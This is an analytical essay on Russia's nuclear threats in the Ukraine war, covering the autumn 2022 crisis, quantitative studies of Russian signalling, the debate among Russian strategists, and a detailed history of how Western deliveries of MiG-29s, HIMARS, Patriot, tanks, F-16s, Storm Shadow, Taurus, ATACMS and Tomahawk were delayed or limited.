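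On 19 November 2026 the American, Russian and Chinese leaders met in Shenzhen, agreed to negotiate on reducing nuclear risks, and declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Vesti.bg's *Медведев заплаши с „превантивен ядрен удар“* (2026) notes that Medvedev made his next threat only days later. In an article published on 23 November in the Moscow Journal of International Law, he argued that massive non-nuclear attacks could justify a pre-emptive Russian nuclear strike if they led to "man-made, environmental, or social catastrophes", as quoted in TASS's *Medvedev cites grounds for Russia's preemptive nuclear strike*. He also claimed that Ukraine and NATO had already created situations in which Russia could consider a strike, and that in some cases it would be obliged to act. NDTV Profit's *Russia's Nuclear Warning* (2026) adds the qualification that the war had not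 yet made nuclear use directly necessary.

Medvedev's legal case is weaker than it sounds. The doctrine lists environmental and social disasters among the dangers that Russian deterrence should prevent, but not among the conditions for nuclear use. He combined the disasters from the first list with the air attacks from the second. He also relied on a threat to the existence of the state, which is the 2020 wording. Adevărul reports that he admitted the doctrine does not directly provide for preventive use.

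ISW judged that the article was probably part of a coordinated campaign to frighten Western governments, according to Fakti.bg, a Bulgarian news site. ISW also argued that Ukraine had attacked internationally recognised Russian territory for years without making nuclear use more likely. However, Adam Stulberg, a specialist on Russian security policy at Georgia Tech, argued in *Reading Russia's Nuclear Threats* (July 2026) that Russian setbacks and bolder Ukrainian strikes had made the threats more credible again. He is particularly worried that repeated small attacks on Russia's nuclear bombers might make the Kremlin fear a slow loss of its deterrent. That fear would be exaggerated while the rest of Russia's arsenal is safe, but it could still lead to war.

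### What the counts show

*Deter and Divide*, a CSIS study by Williams and colleagues, looks for a pattern in Russia's threats. It collects nearly 450 public statements, policy announcements and military developments from the first 18 months of the war. These include Western responses as well as Russian signals, so the total is not a count of threats. The study then compares the signals with events on the battlefield and divides the period into three phases.

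From February to July 2022 Russia mainly warned NATO not to intervene. From August to October, as Ukraine counterattacked and Russian troops retreated, Russia's nuclear signals rose to their highest level of the period. From November 2022 to July 2023 the tone was milder, although Russia objected to particular weapons and to attacks on Crimea. Putin also applied pressure by suspending Russia's part in New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest nuclear arsenals, in February 2023 and announcing the Belarus deployment in March. The main finding is that Russia escalated its signalling when it was losing ground. CSIS does not claim to know why the signals eased, but mentions Western warnings, India and China, and the course of the fighting as possible causes.

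The finding rests largely on one episode. Russia faced a military collapse only once in those 18 months, and its loudest threats came then. Later events give the finding some support, because Russia's new doctrine and its launch of the Oreshnik missile followed Ukraine's occupation of part of Kursk and missile strikes into Russia. But in both cases Ukraine's partners were also expanding their help, so comparing dates cannot separate the two causes.

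Horovitz and Smetana rated the severity of over 400 statements and actions from autumn 2021 to January 2025. Their total is lower than that of CSIS, although their period is more than twice as long, which shows how much such totals depend on what researchers include. They acknowledge that they chose the entries they thought relevant and that the ratings involve judgement.

Project RuBase, led by Stulberg and the Dutch-based analyst Stephan De Spiegeleire, tried to reduce the element of choice. Georgia Tech's *Applying AI to Decipher Putin's Red Lines* says the team collected about 250,000 documents from 36 official Russian sources, including the Kremlin website and government Telegram channels. A language model picked out passages that might contain a red line or a nuclear threat and classified them by source, target, intensity and about 30 other features, while researchers checked its work.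 The team found 1,924 red-line statements and 357 nuclear threats. Stulberg's own article puts the number of nuclear threats since 2022 at "well over a hundred". The count of 357 probably includes the same threat each time an official repeated it.

The team then linked the statements to week-by-week data on fighting, military aid, sanctions and diplomacy. Red-line statements mostly came after Western actions, a result the team reports with 99.9 percent confidence. These statements tended to be formulaic complaints about arms deliveries and political decisions. Nuclear threats were rarer and were more closely associated with Ukrainian military action, above all attacks on Russian soil. Stulberg and De Spiegeleire conclude that Western analysts may be wrong to treat a red line as an ordinary deterrent threat, which should come before the act it is meant to prevent.

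This is the best quantitative evidence on the subject, but the order of events is less clear than the confidence level suggests. Western governments usually discussed a new weapon in public for weeks before they approved it, and then delivered it months later. A Russian warning could follow the first newspaper report and still come well before the delivery. A complaint about one missile may also be a warning against sending the next one. The statistics show that Russian officials were responding to events, but can't show that they had stopped trying to influence later ones.

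### Autumn 2022, step by step

In August 2022, Putin told a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that nobody could win a nuclear war, and Shoigu said that Russia had no military need for nuclear weapons in Ukraine. The conference failed because Russia alone, of 191 states, blocked the final document.

In early September Ukrainian troops broke through in the Kharkiv region and took the rail hub of Izium within days. On 21 September Putin called up 300,000 reservists, promised to use all available means to protect Russia's territory, and said he was not bluffing. On 30 September he declared that four Ukrainian regions now belonged to Russia, although his army held nearly all of Luhansk and only parts of the other three. Lavrov had already said that Russian doctrine would apply to any territory that Russia wrote into its constitution. On 1 October the Russians abandoned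 Lyman, and Ramzan Kadyrov, the head of Chechnya, urged Putin to use low-yield nuclear weapons. In the south, Ukraine was pushing towards the Dnipro and cutting the supply routes of some 30,000 Russian soldiers on the river's western bank, around the city of Kherson.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said publicly in late September that any use of nuclear weapons would have "catastrophic consequences" for Russia and that Washington had told the Kremlin so directly. On 6 October Biden told Democratic donors that the world had not faced the prospect of Armageddon since the Cuban missile crisis. He linked the danger to the Russian army's poor performance.

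The public learned of the intelligence behind these remarks much later. David Sanger reported in *The New York Times* in March 2024 that the CIA had warned Biden that the chance of nuclear use might rise to 50 percent or higher if Ukrainian forces broke through the Russian lines and seemed about to retake Crimea. The evidence included intercepted conversations between Russian officers, one of them a very senior commander, about how to use a nuclear weapon on the battlefield. The journalist Bob Woodward reported in his book *War* (2024) that the White House estimate had climbed from 5 percent to 10 and then to 50, and that the highest figure applied if Russian troops at Kherson were encircled.

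Many retellings omit the condition and imply that the United States put the chance of nuclear war at 50 percent. The overall risk was lower, because the Ukrainians might not have encircled any Russian forces. If the chance of encirclement was one in five, for instance, a 50 percent risk in that event would add 10 percentage points to the total. The 50 percent figure was the considered guess of people who had read the intercepts, since there were no past cases to calculate it from. Both accounts depend on officials who wanted the public to understand how serious the moment had been.

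Lloyd Austin, the American defence secretary, telephoned Shoigu on 21 October. According to the blog post *We know you are contemplating the use of tactical nuclear weapons*, he reportedly told Shoigu that Washington knew Russia was considering a tactical nuclear strike, and that if it carried one out, the United States would reconsider all the restraints it had observed in Ukraine. Shoigu objected to being threatened. CSIS reports that the United States, Britain and France privately threatened to retaliate with conventional weapons, while most public statements left the response vague. But Emmanuel Macron said on French television that France would not answer a nuclear strike on Ukraine with one of its own.

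Two days after Austin's call, Shoigu rang several Western defence ministers and accused Ukraine of preparing a "dirty bomb", an ordinary explosive that scatters radioactive material. Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the Russian general staff, made similar calls, and Russia's ambassador wrote to the UN secretary general. Russia's defence ministry announced that its troops were preparing to operate in radioactive conditions. Russia had made such claims since the invasion, but now it called the danger imminent and had many officials repeat the claim at once. Western governments feared that Russia was preparing an excuse for a nuclear strike, or planned to set off a radioactive device and blame Ukraine. Ukraine invited international inspectors, who visited the sites Russia had named and found nothing.

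On 26 October Rajnath Singh, the Indian defence minister, told Shoigu that using nuclear weapons "goes against the basic tenets of humanity". At about the same time Putin repeated the dirty-bomb story but said Russia had "no need" to use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine. The warnings stopped abruptly the next day. On 2 November the Russian foreign ministry reaffirmed that nobody should ever fight a nuclear war. On 4 November Xi Jinping met the German chancellor in Beijing and called on the world to oppose the use or threat of nuclear weapons.

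India and China had influence in Moscow because they were buying Russian oil that Western countries had stopped buying, and Russia could not afford to lose both. The Chinese statement cannot have ended the dirty-bomb campaign, which was already over. Beijing may have sent a private message earlier, but no document shows it. The timing fits Singh's call better, though it also fits Austin's warnings and the fact that nobody outside Russia believed the accusation. Williams and colleagues point out that both countries were publicly opposing nuclear use for the first time in the war, and conclude only that the two seem to have played a role.

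On 9 November Shoigu appeared on television and ordered his troops to leave Kherson city, the only regional capital Russia had captured since February. They had crossed the river by 11 November, mostly in good order. Three days later the CIA director, William Burns, met his Russian counterpart in Ankara and warned him against using nuclear weapons, but by then the immediate danger had passed.

### A near miss or an empty threat

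Several people who saw the intelligence believe that Russia came close to using a nuclear weapon. Burns said in 2024 that there had been a genuine risk of tactical nuclear use in autumn 2022. *The New York Times* reported in November 2022 that Russian military leaders had discussed when they might use a nuclear weapon, though Putin had not taken part. If they are right, the warnings mattered, and so did the retreat, because it removed the situation in which Putin was most likely to act. The blog post that reproduces Austin's words makes the strongest claim, that the trapping of 30,000 Russian conscripts on a riverbank very nearly caused a nuclear war.

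Sceptics point out that American officials saw no warheads leave their storage sites in 2022, and Sanger reports that Biden's briefers told him this. Russia declared the Kherson region part of its territory in September, threatened to defend such territory with every means, and then gave up the regional capital six weeks later without using a nuclear weapon. This was Russia's clearest occasion to carry out its threats. Stulberg writes that the fears "proved unfounded" and that many observers afterwards blamed Western governments for delaying aid. The dirty-bomb campaign looked staged from the start, and the intercepted conversations might have been staged too, since Russian officers know that the Americans listen to them.

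The lack of any detected warhead movement is good evidence that Russia had not decided to strike, but it is weaker than it seems. CNN reported in 2024 that American officials were not certain they would have noticed Russia moving only one or a few low-yield weapons. Generals also plan for events that never happen, so the intercepts are weak evidence of Putin's intentions. The retreat from Kherson may show that Putin never meant to use a nuclear weapon, or that he withdrew in time to avoid the choice. The condition attached to the 50 percent estimate was never met, so the estimate was never tested.

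Stulberg and De Spiegeleire suggest that Russian threats can be read as "reflexive control", whether or not Putin was sincere. Soviet theorists used the term for shaping what an opponent perceives so that he chooses, apparently freely, what suits you. Vague and inconsistent threats are useful for this because a Western government that cannot tell whether a red line is real may hold back without Russia having to act. According to Georgia Tech's account, the tactic appears to have backfired, since Western governments tended to increase their support after the warnings. Stulberg and De Spiegeleire take explicit nuclear threats more seriously than the red lines, and see them as closer to the kind Schelling described.

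My reading of the evidence would be too confident if it chose either extreme.

Most likely, Russian officers seriously discussed nuclear use, Putin took no visible step towards it, and the danger would have grown if Ukraine had trapped the Russian forces at Kherson.

### The argument inside Russia

Russian strategists noticed that their government's threats had not stopped the arms deliveries, and they have argued about why ever since. Sergei Karaganov, a foreign policy scholar with access to the Kremlin, opened the public debate in June 2023. He argued that the West had lost its fear of nuclear war and that Russia should restore that fear by lowering its nuclear threshold and, if necessary, striking targets in Europe. He doubted that an American president would sacrifice Boston to avenge Poznań. His supporters call the policy "intimidation", as opposed to mere deterrence.

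*Debates on Dynamite*, a late 2025 article for the Russian International Affairs Council by a junior researcher at Moscow's Primakov Institute, argues against him. It agrees that the West weakened Russia's warnings by discussing each delivery in the press and consulting allies at length before sending the weapon. But it denies that deterrence failed, because Snyder's paradox predicts proxy wars between nuclear powers. Russia could not make Washington or London abandon Kyiv with a nuclear threat, because it had no rational reason to carry the threat out.

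Some Russian experts hope to get round this with a "signalling" strike, a single explosion over the sea or at a remote military site that would show resolve and kill few people or none. The article argues that the West might back down, since Russia cares more about Ukraine, but might instead reply with a signalling strike of its own, after which nobody could predict the next move. It cites Proud Prophet, a 1983 American war game in which the Soviet team mistook a limited American strike for the start of a general attack and launched everything. The umpires estimated 500 million dead within a day. The article favours reserving signalling strikes for a real war in which NATO was gaining the upper hand over Russia.

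He also considers tactical strikes on the Fortress Belt in Donetsk region. He believes warheads of a few kilotons or less would make the Ukrainian defences collapse almost at once, but that the diplomatic damage would cancel out whatever Russia had gained. Alexander Gabuev, who directs the Carnegie Russia Eurasia Center in Berlin, told Bloomberg that even the military gain would be small, because the armies are now so dispersed. Gabuev's argument is stronger, because the article itself describes a defence that depends on a zone where drones hit anything that moves, and a few explosions would not remove the drone crews spread out behind it.

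At the St Petersburg economic forum in June 2024, Karaganov put his case to Putin, who replied that Russia did not need nuclear weapons to win but left open a change to the doctrine. The article concludes that the Russian leadership has never considered tactical nuclear use or a policy of intimidation, which is hard to reconcile with the reports of October 2022. Putin has so far refused a nuclear strike, but he has adopted some of the hawks' milder ideas for signalling. CNA found a Russian military article that recommended placing dual-capable weapons beyond Russia's borders, as Russia did in Belarus. It also found writers who want demonstration strikes and earlier escalation in what they now call proxy wars. The new doctrine, issued five months after the forum, lowered the declared threshold for nuclear use, as Karaganov had asked.

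## Which weapons were withheld, delayed or limited

Russia's threats did not stop Western arms deliveries, but many weapons came late, in small numbers or with rules about where Ukraine could fire them. Of the nine systems Ukraine pressed hardest for, seven arrived, but two cruise missiles, Germany's Taurus and America's Tomahawk, still have not. *For as Long as It Works* (Idarand, 2025), a study for an Estonian research centre, argues that Russia's nuclear signalling failed to prevent most deliveries but influenced which weapons governments sent, when and on what conditions.

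The delays in the table run from the first prominent public request to approval, and then to first use. The starting dates are approximate because Ukrainian officials often asked in private first. For the two missiles Ukraine never received, the count runs to December 2026.

| Weapon | Public request | First refusal and stated reason | Approval | First use | Months to approval / first use | What Russia threatened, then did |
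|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish MiG-29 | March 2022 | March 2022, US: Moscow might see the transfer as escalation | March 2023 | Spring 2023 | 12 / 13 | Said states lending airfields to Ukraine's jets could become parties to the war; did not attack Poland over the jets |
| HIMARS | April 2022 | 30 May 2022, US: no rockets that can strike into Russia | 31 May 2022, with short-range rockets | June 2022 | 1.5 / 2 | Putin threatened new targets if longer-range missiles came; Russia hunted the launchers in Ukraine |
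| Patriot | Before the invasion | March 2022, US: American troops would have to operate it | December 2022 | May 2023 | 10 / 14, from the invasion | Called the batteries legitimate targets; fired missiles at them in Ukraine |
| Western tanks | March 2022 | 2022, Germany: no step without allies | January 2023 | June 2023 | 10 / 14 | Speaker of parliament warned of global catastrophe; Russia attacked the tanks in battle |
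| F-16 | January 2023 | January 2023, US: Ukraine did not need them yet | August 2023 | August 2024 | 7 / 19 | Lavrov called them a nuclear threat; Russia struck Ukrainian airfields |
| Storm Shadow / SCALP | February 2023 | None | May 2023 (UK), July 2023 (France) | May 2023; in Russia November 2024 | 3 / 3 | Promised a military response; fired the Oreshnik after the first use in Russia |
| ATACMS | July 2022 | July 2022, US: risk of a third world war | September 2023 | October 2023; in Russia November 2024 | 14 / 15 (28 to use in Russia) | Called longer-range missiles a red line; issued its new doctrine and fired the Oreshnik in the week of their first use in Russia |
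| Taurus | May 2023 | October 2023, Germany: risk of escalation | None | None | 43 so far | Claimed a right to strike German military sites; had no delivery to answer |
| Tomahawk | September 2025 | October 2025, US: own stocks, and escalation | None | None | 15 so far | Putin warned of a new stage of escalation; had no delivery to answer |

Russia probably applied more pressure than its public threats show. Gressel (2024), in *Fear and Laughter at Russia’s Attempts at Nuclear Blackmail in Ukraine*, sees strong indications that Moscow also made nuclear threats in closed talks with Western governments over long-range weapons, combat aircraft and some kinds of armoured vehicle.

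### MiG-29s, rocket launchers and Patriots

On 8 March 2022 Poland offered to fly its MiG-29s to Ramstein, an American air base in Germany, and let the United States pass them on to Ukraine. Ukrainian pilots already flew the Soviet-designed fighter, so they would not have needed months of training. Neither Poland nor the United States wanted the jets to take off for Ukraine from its own bases, and the Pentagon turned the plan down within a day. According to Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Russia's Managed Escalation in Ukraine* (2022), Washington feared that Moscow would see the transfer as direct American intervention and that a MiG-29 could reach Moscow. The second fear was far-fetched, since Ukraine already had MiG-29s and had not sent them there.

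American officials also said that the extra jets would add little, because Ukraine still had planes it could fly. They helped find spare parts for those planes instead, which had some of the same effect without a visible transfer. A year later Poland and Slovakia gave Ukraine their MiG-29s directly, and Washington did not object. In December 2025 the Polish general staff confirmed talks about giving Ukraine more MiG-29s in return for Ukrainian drone technology.

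HIMARS is a truck-mounted launcher that can fire guided rockets with a range of about 80 kilometres, or a single ATACMS ballistic missile with a range of up to 300. The Biden administration considered Ukraine's request for about six weeks, much longer than it took to approve ordinary howitzers. On 30 May 2022 Biden said he would not send rocket systems that could strike into Russia. A day later he approved the launchers with only the shorter-range rockets, after Zelensky had promised not to fire them at Russia. The promise mattered more than the range, because even the shorter-range rockets can hit the Russian city of Belgorod from the Ukrainian side of the border.

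*The Wall Street Journal* reported in December 2022 that, besides relying on the promise, the Pentagon had secretly altered the launchers so that they could not fire ATACMS, even if Ukraine obtained some elsewhere. That same week the State Department said that the United States was "not encouraging or enabling Ukraine to strike beyond its borders". Idarand notes that Washington followed this principle until November 2024. Ukraine used the launchers from June 2022 against depots and headquarters behind the front, and Russia did not react as officials had feared. Putin had threatened to hit new targets, but no attack outside Ukraine followed.

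Patriot, an American air-defence system, is one of the few systems in Ukraine that can shoot down ballistic missiles, and it threatens nobody on the ground in Russia. In March 2022 a Pentagon official ruled it out because American soldiers would have to go with it. After Russia began bombing Ukraine's power grid in October, the US changed its position, and Biden promised a battery when Zelensky visited Washington in December. Ukrainian crews then learned to operate it in about ten weeks at an American army base. The March objection therefore rested partly on an assumption that Ukrainians would take longer to learn.

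Since 2025 the problem has been a shortage of interceptors, which has had little to do with concern about escalation. In July 2025 the Pentagon paused some shipments because its own stocks were low, but Trump soon reversed the decision. In September 2026 Germany promised Ukraine PAC-2 missiles, an older type of Patriot interceptor, from its army's own stocks (cash.ch, *Deutscher Verteidigungsminister sagt Ukraine umfangreiche Waffenlieferungen zu*). Defence minister Boris Pistorius made the promise days after his government blamed Russia for a failed drone attack in Leipzig, and said such behaviour only strengthened Germany's resolve.

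The following month a Ukrainian official told *The Washington Post* that Ukraine had only "a few" interceptors left. Friendly countries were ready to hand over more, but they needed Washington's consent to transfer American weapons. Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary, had neither refused consent nor finished the paperwork. Antena 3's *SUA blochează accesul Ucrainei la interceptoare Patriot*, which relays the *Post*'s report, notes that the delay came during a quarrel between Trump and Zelensky. Trump blamed Ukraine's attacks on Russian refineries for high energy prices before the congressional elections.

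### Tanks and F-16s

In March 2022 Zelensky asked NATO for one percent of its tanks. Eastern European states sent Soviet models, but for ten months nobody sent a Western one. The obvious choice was the German-built Leopard 2, which many European armies owned but could not give away without Germany's permission. Chancellor Olaf Scholz said Germany would not act alone. The Pentagon did not want to send its own Abrams, which burns jet fuel and needs a lot of maintenance. Britain promised its Challenger 2 on 14 January 2023, and on 25 January Germany promised Leopards and the United States promised Abrams.

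Scholz's insistence that allies send tanks too reflected both alliance politics and fear of Russia. If Germany had sent tanks alone, Moscow could have singled it out, but it could hardly punish a dozen countries at once. Biden agreed to send Abrams tanks despite the Pentagon's practical objections, largely to get Germany to release the Leopards. The tanks had a modest effect on the battlefield. The Associated Press reported in April 2024 that Ukraine had pulled its Abrams back from the front because Russian drones found them too easily. Australia has since sent 49 of its own Abrams.

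After its allies agreed to send tanks, Ukraine asked for the F-16, an American fighter that several European air forces were replacing. Biden told a reporter on 30 January 2023 that he would not send any. His officials argued that air defence, artillery and armour were more urgent and that the jets would take a long time to bring into service. In May he agreed to let Ukrainian pilots train on them. Lavrov said in July that Russia would regard the jets as a nuclear threat, because some NATO countries use them to carry nuclear bombs. In August Biden allowed Denmark and the Netherlands to transfer their F-16s to Ukraine.

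The first F-16s arrived in summer 2024, a year after the approval. Ukraine spent that year training pilots and mechanics and preparing airfields, which it could have started sooner if Washington had agreed sooner. The programme continues under Trump, though the United States no longer pays for it. On 26 November 2026 Washington approved a 622-million-dollar sale of maintenance equipment for Ukraine's F-16s, with money from Belgium, Denmark, the Netherlands and Norway, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Trump und Rutte warnen Russland vor Ausweitung seines Krieges in der Ukraine* (2026).

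### Storm Shadow and Taurus

Britain and France jointly developed an air-launched cruise missile that the British call Storm Shadow and the French call SCALP. It flies more than 250 kilometres and can penetrate bunkers. In May 2023 Britain became the first country to give Ukraine a missile of this range, three months after Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had promised longer-range weapons. France followed in July. Russia promised a military response and attacked the Ukrainian airfields used by the aircraft that launched the missiles, but it took no new action against Britain.

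Britain was quick to send Ukraine Storm Shadow missiles but slower to let it fire them into Russia. UNN's *Britain is providing Ukraine with a new batch of long-range Storm Shadow* (2026) reports that until the end of 2024 Ukraine could use them only in the combat zone on its own territory. Britain agreed to send another batch in October 2026, after Zelensky met the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in London. Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that the British government regards strikes on Russian sites involved in attacks on Ukraine's civilians as defensive. Kyiv Independent's *UK to resupply Ukraine with more Storm Shadow missiles to strike Russia* notes that in August Britain and France also gave Ukraine permission to build the missile itself.

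Germany's Taurus is a similar missile with twice the range, about 500 kilometres. Ukraine formally asked for it in May 2023, and Scholz refused partly because he feared escalation, according to cash.ch's *'Niemals aufgeben': Selenskyj hofft weiter auf den Taurus*. In February 2024 he said Germany must not take part in choosing targets, and implied that German soldiers would have to program Taurus. Days later Russian state media published an intercepted call in which German air force officers discussed how Ukraine might use Taurus against the bridge to Crimea, and talked about training Ukrainians so that Germany would not be directly involved. The recording embarrassed the air force, but it suggested that Scholz's objection was political and that there were technical ways round it.

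During his 2025 election campaign, Friedrich Merz was open to sending Taurus if European partners agreed. He became chancellor in May 2025 and has not sent it. In July 2026 Pistorius told the newspaper *Bild* that he did not think Ukraine still needed the missile. *Писториус высказался по поводу поставок дальнобойных ракет Taurus на Украину* (Королева, 2026), an article in the Russian government's newspaper, adds that Merz had made the same argument, on the grounds that Ukraine now has its own long-range weapons. It also repeats Moscow's claim that a delivery would entitle Russia to strike German military sites.

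Limited stocks can't fully explain Germany's refusal to send Ukraine Taurus missiles, because it has delivered some of its own to Sweden. In October 2026 Merz released a billion euros for Ukraine to buy interceptor drones and longer-range weapons, but again excluded Taurus. Germany therefore pays for Ukrainian weapons that hit Russia but refuses to supply a German one, which makes sense if Berlin's main fear is that Russia would hold Germany responsible for a particular strike.

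Zelensky renewed his request for Taurus missiles on German television in November, saying that Ukraine had to destroy Russian missile launchers on the ground because the United States could not supply enough interceptors. Fabian Hoffmann, a missile specialist quoted in Portal Obronny's *Zełenski ponownie apeluje o pociski Taurus* (2026), thinks Taurus is a poor weapon for this because mobile launchers drive away and each missile costs several million euros. Its proper targets are bunkers, bridges, command posts and ammunition stores. Ukraine could certainly use a weapon against those, so Hoffmann's point weakens Zelensky's argument more than it weakens the case for Taurus. Hoffmann also considers the matter closed.

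### ATACMS from the first request to the first strike on Russia

ATACMS has the best-documented history of these weapons. The United States had the missile from the start, and Ukraine had the launcher from June 2022, though the Pentagon had secretly altered it so that it couldn't fire long-range missiles. Apart from reversing that change, Ukraine needed only the missiles and permission to use them.

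Sullivan gave the first public refusal on 22 July 2022, saying that Biden would not send ATACMS and that Washington wanted to help Ukraine without heading towards a third world war. In September the Russian foreign ministry said that supplying longer-range missiles would cross a red line and make the United States a party to the conflict. Eurasia Daily Monitor reported that autumn that the administration feared unconventional, possibly nuclear, escalation if Ukraine fired ATACMS at military targets in Crimea. Explosions had damaged several Russian bases there since August, and Russia had not escalated in that way. The article inferred, too pessimistically as it turned out, that Washington would send ATACMS only if Russia first used something like a tactical nuclear weapon.

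In early 2023 Pentagon officials gave Ukraine a different reason for withholding ATACMS, that the United States had few to spare and needed them for its own war plans. This was plausible because the US Army's stock was limited, but it had also been limited the previous July, when officials talked mainly about escalation. Meanwhile Britain sent Storm Shadow, which had a similar range, and Ukraine used it against Crimea without provoking a Russian attack on NATO.

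Biden approved ATACMS for Ukraine in September 2023 without announcing it. The public learned that the missiles had arrived only when Ukraine first fired them, on 17 October, at airfields near Berdiansk and Luhansk, both in occupied territory. They were M39s, the oldest version, which fly about 165 kilometres and scatter small bomblets. The M39 could not reach as far into Russia as later versions, and the American army could spare it more easily. Because the choice met both objections to sending ATACMS, it doesn't show which one mattered more. Putin called the delivery another American mistake.

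Biden secretly approved the 300-kilometre version next, early in 2024, and it went into an aid package that the Pentagon announced in March without mentioning the missiles. Ukraine fired them at an airfield in Crimea in April. Sullivan confirmed the transfer on 24 April, after the strike, and gave two reasons for it. Russia had started using North Korean ballistic missiles, and new production had eased the army's concern about its own stocks. The timing fits both explanations. But the rule against firing into Russia stayed in place, and nobody attributed that rule to a shortage of missiles.

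The United States first relaxed its ban on strikes inside Russia near Kharkiv. On 10 May 2024 Russian troops crossed the border north of the city, after gathering in plain view on land that Ukraine was not allowed to hit with American rockets. At the end of the month Biden let Ukraine use American weapons, but not ATACMS, against forces on the Russian side that were attacking or preparing to attack the region. Germany gave similar permission for its weapons. In June Sullivan extended the American permission to other parts of the border, saying it was a matter of common sense, not geography. Putin replied that Russia might arm others to strike at Western interests. Ukraine could now use HIMARS rockets against Russian artillery and air defences just over the border, but most of the planes dropping glide bombs on Ukraine flew from bases much further back.

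Ukraine and Britain pressed for more that summer. In August Ukrainian troops with Western vehicles seized part of Russia's Kursk region, while Ukraine was still barred from firing some Western missiles into Russia. In September Putin drew his red line against long-range strikes. Austin argued that no single weapon would decide the war, and that Russia had already moved its glide-bomb aircraft out of ATACMS range. *The New York Times* reported an American intelligence assessment that the missiles would probably not change the course of the war, because Ukraine had too few, and that Russia might retaliate with more force, perhaps against Americans. Biden did not yet decide whether to loosen the restriction.

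Biden gave Ukraine permission to fire ATACMS deeper into Russia on 17 November 2024, less than two weeks after Trump won the election. Officials said the decision was a response to the arrival of thousands of North Korean soldiers, who were about to join Russia's counterattack in Kursk. *US allows Ukraine to fire deeper into Russia ahead of Kursk battle* (Robertson, 2024) called it the latest White House reversal on which weapons to send and how freely Ukraine could use them. Britain and France made similar decisions about their Storm Shadow and SCALP missiles. On 19 November, the day Putin formally lowered his threshold for nuclear use, Ukraine fired ATACMS at an ammunition depot in the Bryansk region (Arhirova and Novikov, 2024, *Ukraine fires US-made longer-range missiles into Russia for first time*). Two days later, Russia fired an Oreshnik missile at Ukraine.

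The first strike on Russia came 28 months after the first refusal. Critics such as Idarand see the delay as self-deterrence that harmed Ukraine. He argues that some weapons came too late, or in too small numbers, to change much at the front. Russia also had time to move aircraft and stores out of range. A defender of the delay could cite Stein's point about testing Moscow's reaction to each step, and add that Russia never attacked NATO. A fairly sympathetic 2022 article in Eurasia Daily Monitor concluded that Washington had managed to arm Ukraine while leaving Russia responsible for any escalation. The permission of November 2024 would have been more useful a year earlier, but Ukraine would still have had few missiles to fire. The Associated Press reported in March 2025 that Ukraine had run out of them.

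### Tomahawk

Tomahawk is an American cruise missile that flies about 1,600 kilometres or more, far enough to reach Moscow from anywhere in Ukraine. Zelensky publicly asked for it in September 2025. For several weeks Trump seemed interested, partly because he was frustrated with Putin. Putin warned that the missiles would mean a new stage of escalation, since Ukraine could not use them without American soldiers. He called Trump on 16 October. The next day Trump met Zelensky at the White House and did not agree to send any Tomahawks. *Трамп не планує надавати Україні ракети Tomahawk* (Литвин, 2025) described the talks as tense. Trump said the United States needed its Tomahawks too, and supplying them could be an escalation.

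There were also practical obstacles to sending Tomahawks. The American navy fires them from ships and submarines, and Ukraine had no suitable launcher. The Russian newspaper Kommersant recalled in October 2026 that training would have taken at least six months and that Washington did not intend to train foreign crews. Training begun in October 2025 could have finished in April 2026, so the time needed for training explains why Ukraine had no Tomahawks that winter but not why it has none now.

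This case doesn't fit well with the argument in *The Curtain Falls on Putin's Nuclear Theater* (Desyatnikov, 2026) that Russian nuclear threats lost their power over Washington in late October 2025. In Desyatnikov's account, Trump had delayed weapons and sanctions for nine months in the hope of a peace deal, then imposed his first major sanctions and responded to Russia's missile tests by threatening to resume nuclear testing. Both moves came within two weeks of the Tomahawk refusal. Trump may well be less afraid of nuclear war than Biden was, but he still refused the weapon Putin had complained about most loudly, and gave escalation as one of his reasons.

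Washington has been just as hesitant about Tomahawks for Germany, a NATO ally. *US Set To Scrap Tomahawk Missile Plan For Germany* (Orlova, 2026) reports that officials told Politico in June 2026 that the United States was about to drop a plan for Tomahawks in Germany, partly because Moscow might see it as escalatory. *Merz verkündet US-Zusage zu Tomahawk-Kauf* (n-tv, 2026) reports that Merz told the German parliament in July that the Americans had agreed to let Germany buy the missiles. Ukraine has received no such offer. Trump told *Time* in the autumn that Zelensky had declined some "very powerful munitions" because he lacked the planes and equipment for them, but Trump did not name the munitions.

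### The reasons officials gave

Fear of escalation was the main reason officials gave for refusing the MiG-29s, limiting HIMARS, initially refusing ATACMS and, in Scholz's case, refusing Taurus. They gave it most openly in 2022. It also best explains the rules on which targets Ukraine could hit. A shortage of missiles could justify sending fewer or saving them for the best targets, but it doesn't explain a ban on firing across the border, because some of the best targets were in Russia.

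Low stocks were a serious constraint on sending Patriot interceptors and a partial one on sending ATACMS and Tomahawk missiles. Shortage was the weakest reason for withholding weapons that a government was about to retire, such as the Danish and Dutch F-16s. It became a stronger reason after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in 2026, because several armies then wanted the same interceptors.

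Training for the F-16 and Patriot took time, but governments could choose when to start it. About seven months of the 19-month wait for the F-16 passed before Washington allowed the transfers, and most of the rest went on preparation. Training doesn't explain the wait for ATACMS, because HIMARS crews already knew how to operate the launcher.

American officials raised cost mostly over the Abrams and the F-16, saying the same money would do more good elsewhere. Cost matters less to Washington now because the United States no longer directly funds new weapons for Ukraine, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Germany, UK push back after US criticizes Ukraine's deep strikes into Russia*. Europe and Canada pay, and buy some of the weapons from American factories.

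Allied politics caused the wait for tanks and much of the confusion over the MiG-29s. Washington also has influence over weapons it does not own, because it can block their resale. A later section weighs these reasons, after the evidence on troops, intelligence and sanctions. Officials had grounds to prefer some explanations in public, since admitting fear of Russia might have encouraged more threats.

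### Limits under Trump, and Ukraine's own missiles

Before he took office, Trump objected to strikes deep inside Russia, telling *Time* in December 2024 that they were only making the war worse. He did not publicly cancel Biden's permission, but *The Wall Street Journal* reported in August 2025 that the Pentagon had for months required Hegseth's approval for ATACMS strikes on Russia, and had blocked them. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, had designed this approval process. In October the same newspaper reported that Washington had loosened the limits on some European missiles, which Trump denied. On 18 November 2025 Ukraine's general staff announced that it had fired ATACMS at military targets in Russia. Others had thought Ukraine had run out of the missiles, so it had either kept some back or received more.

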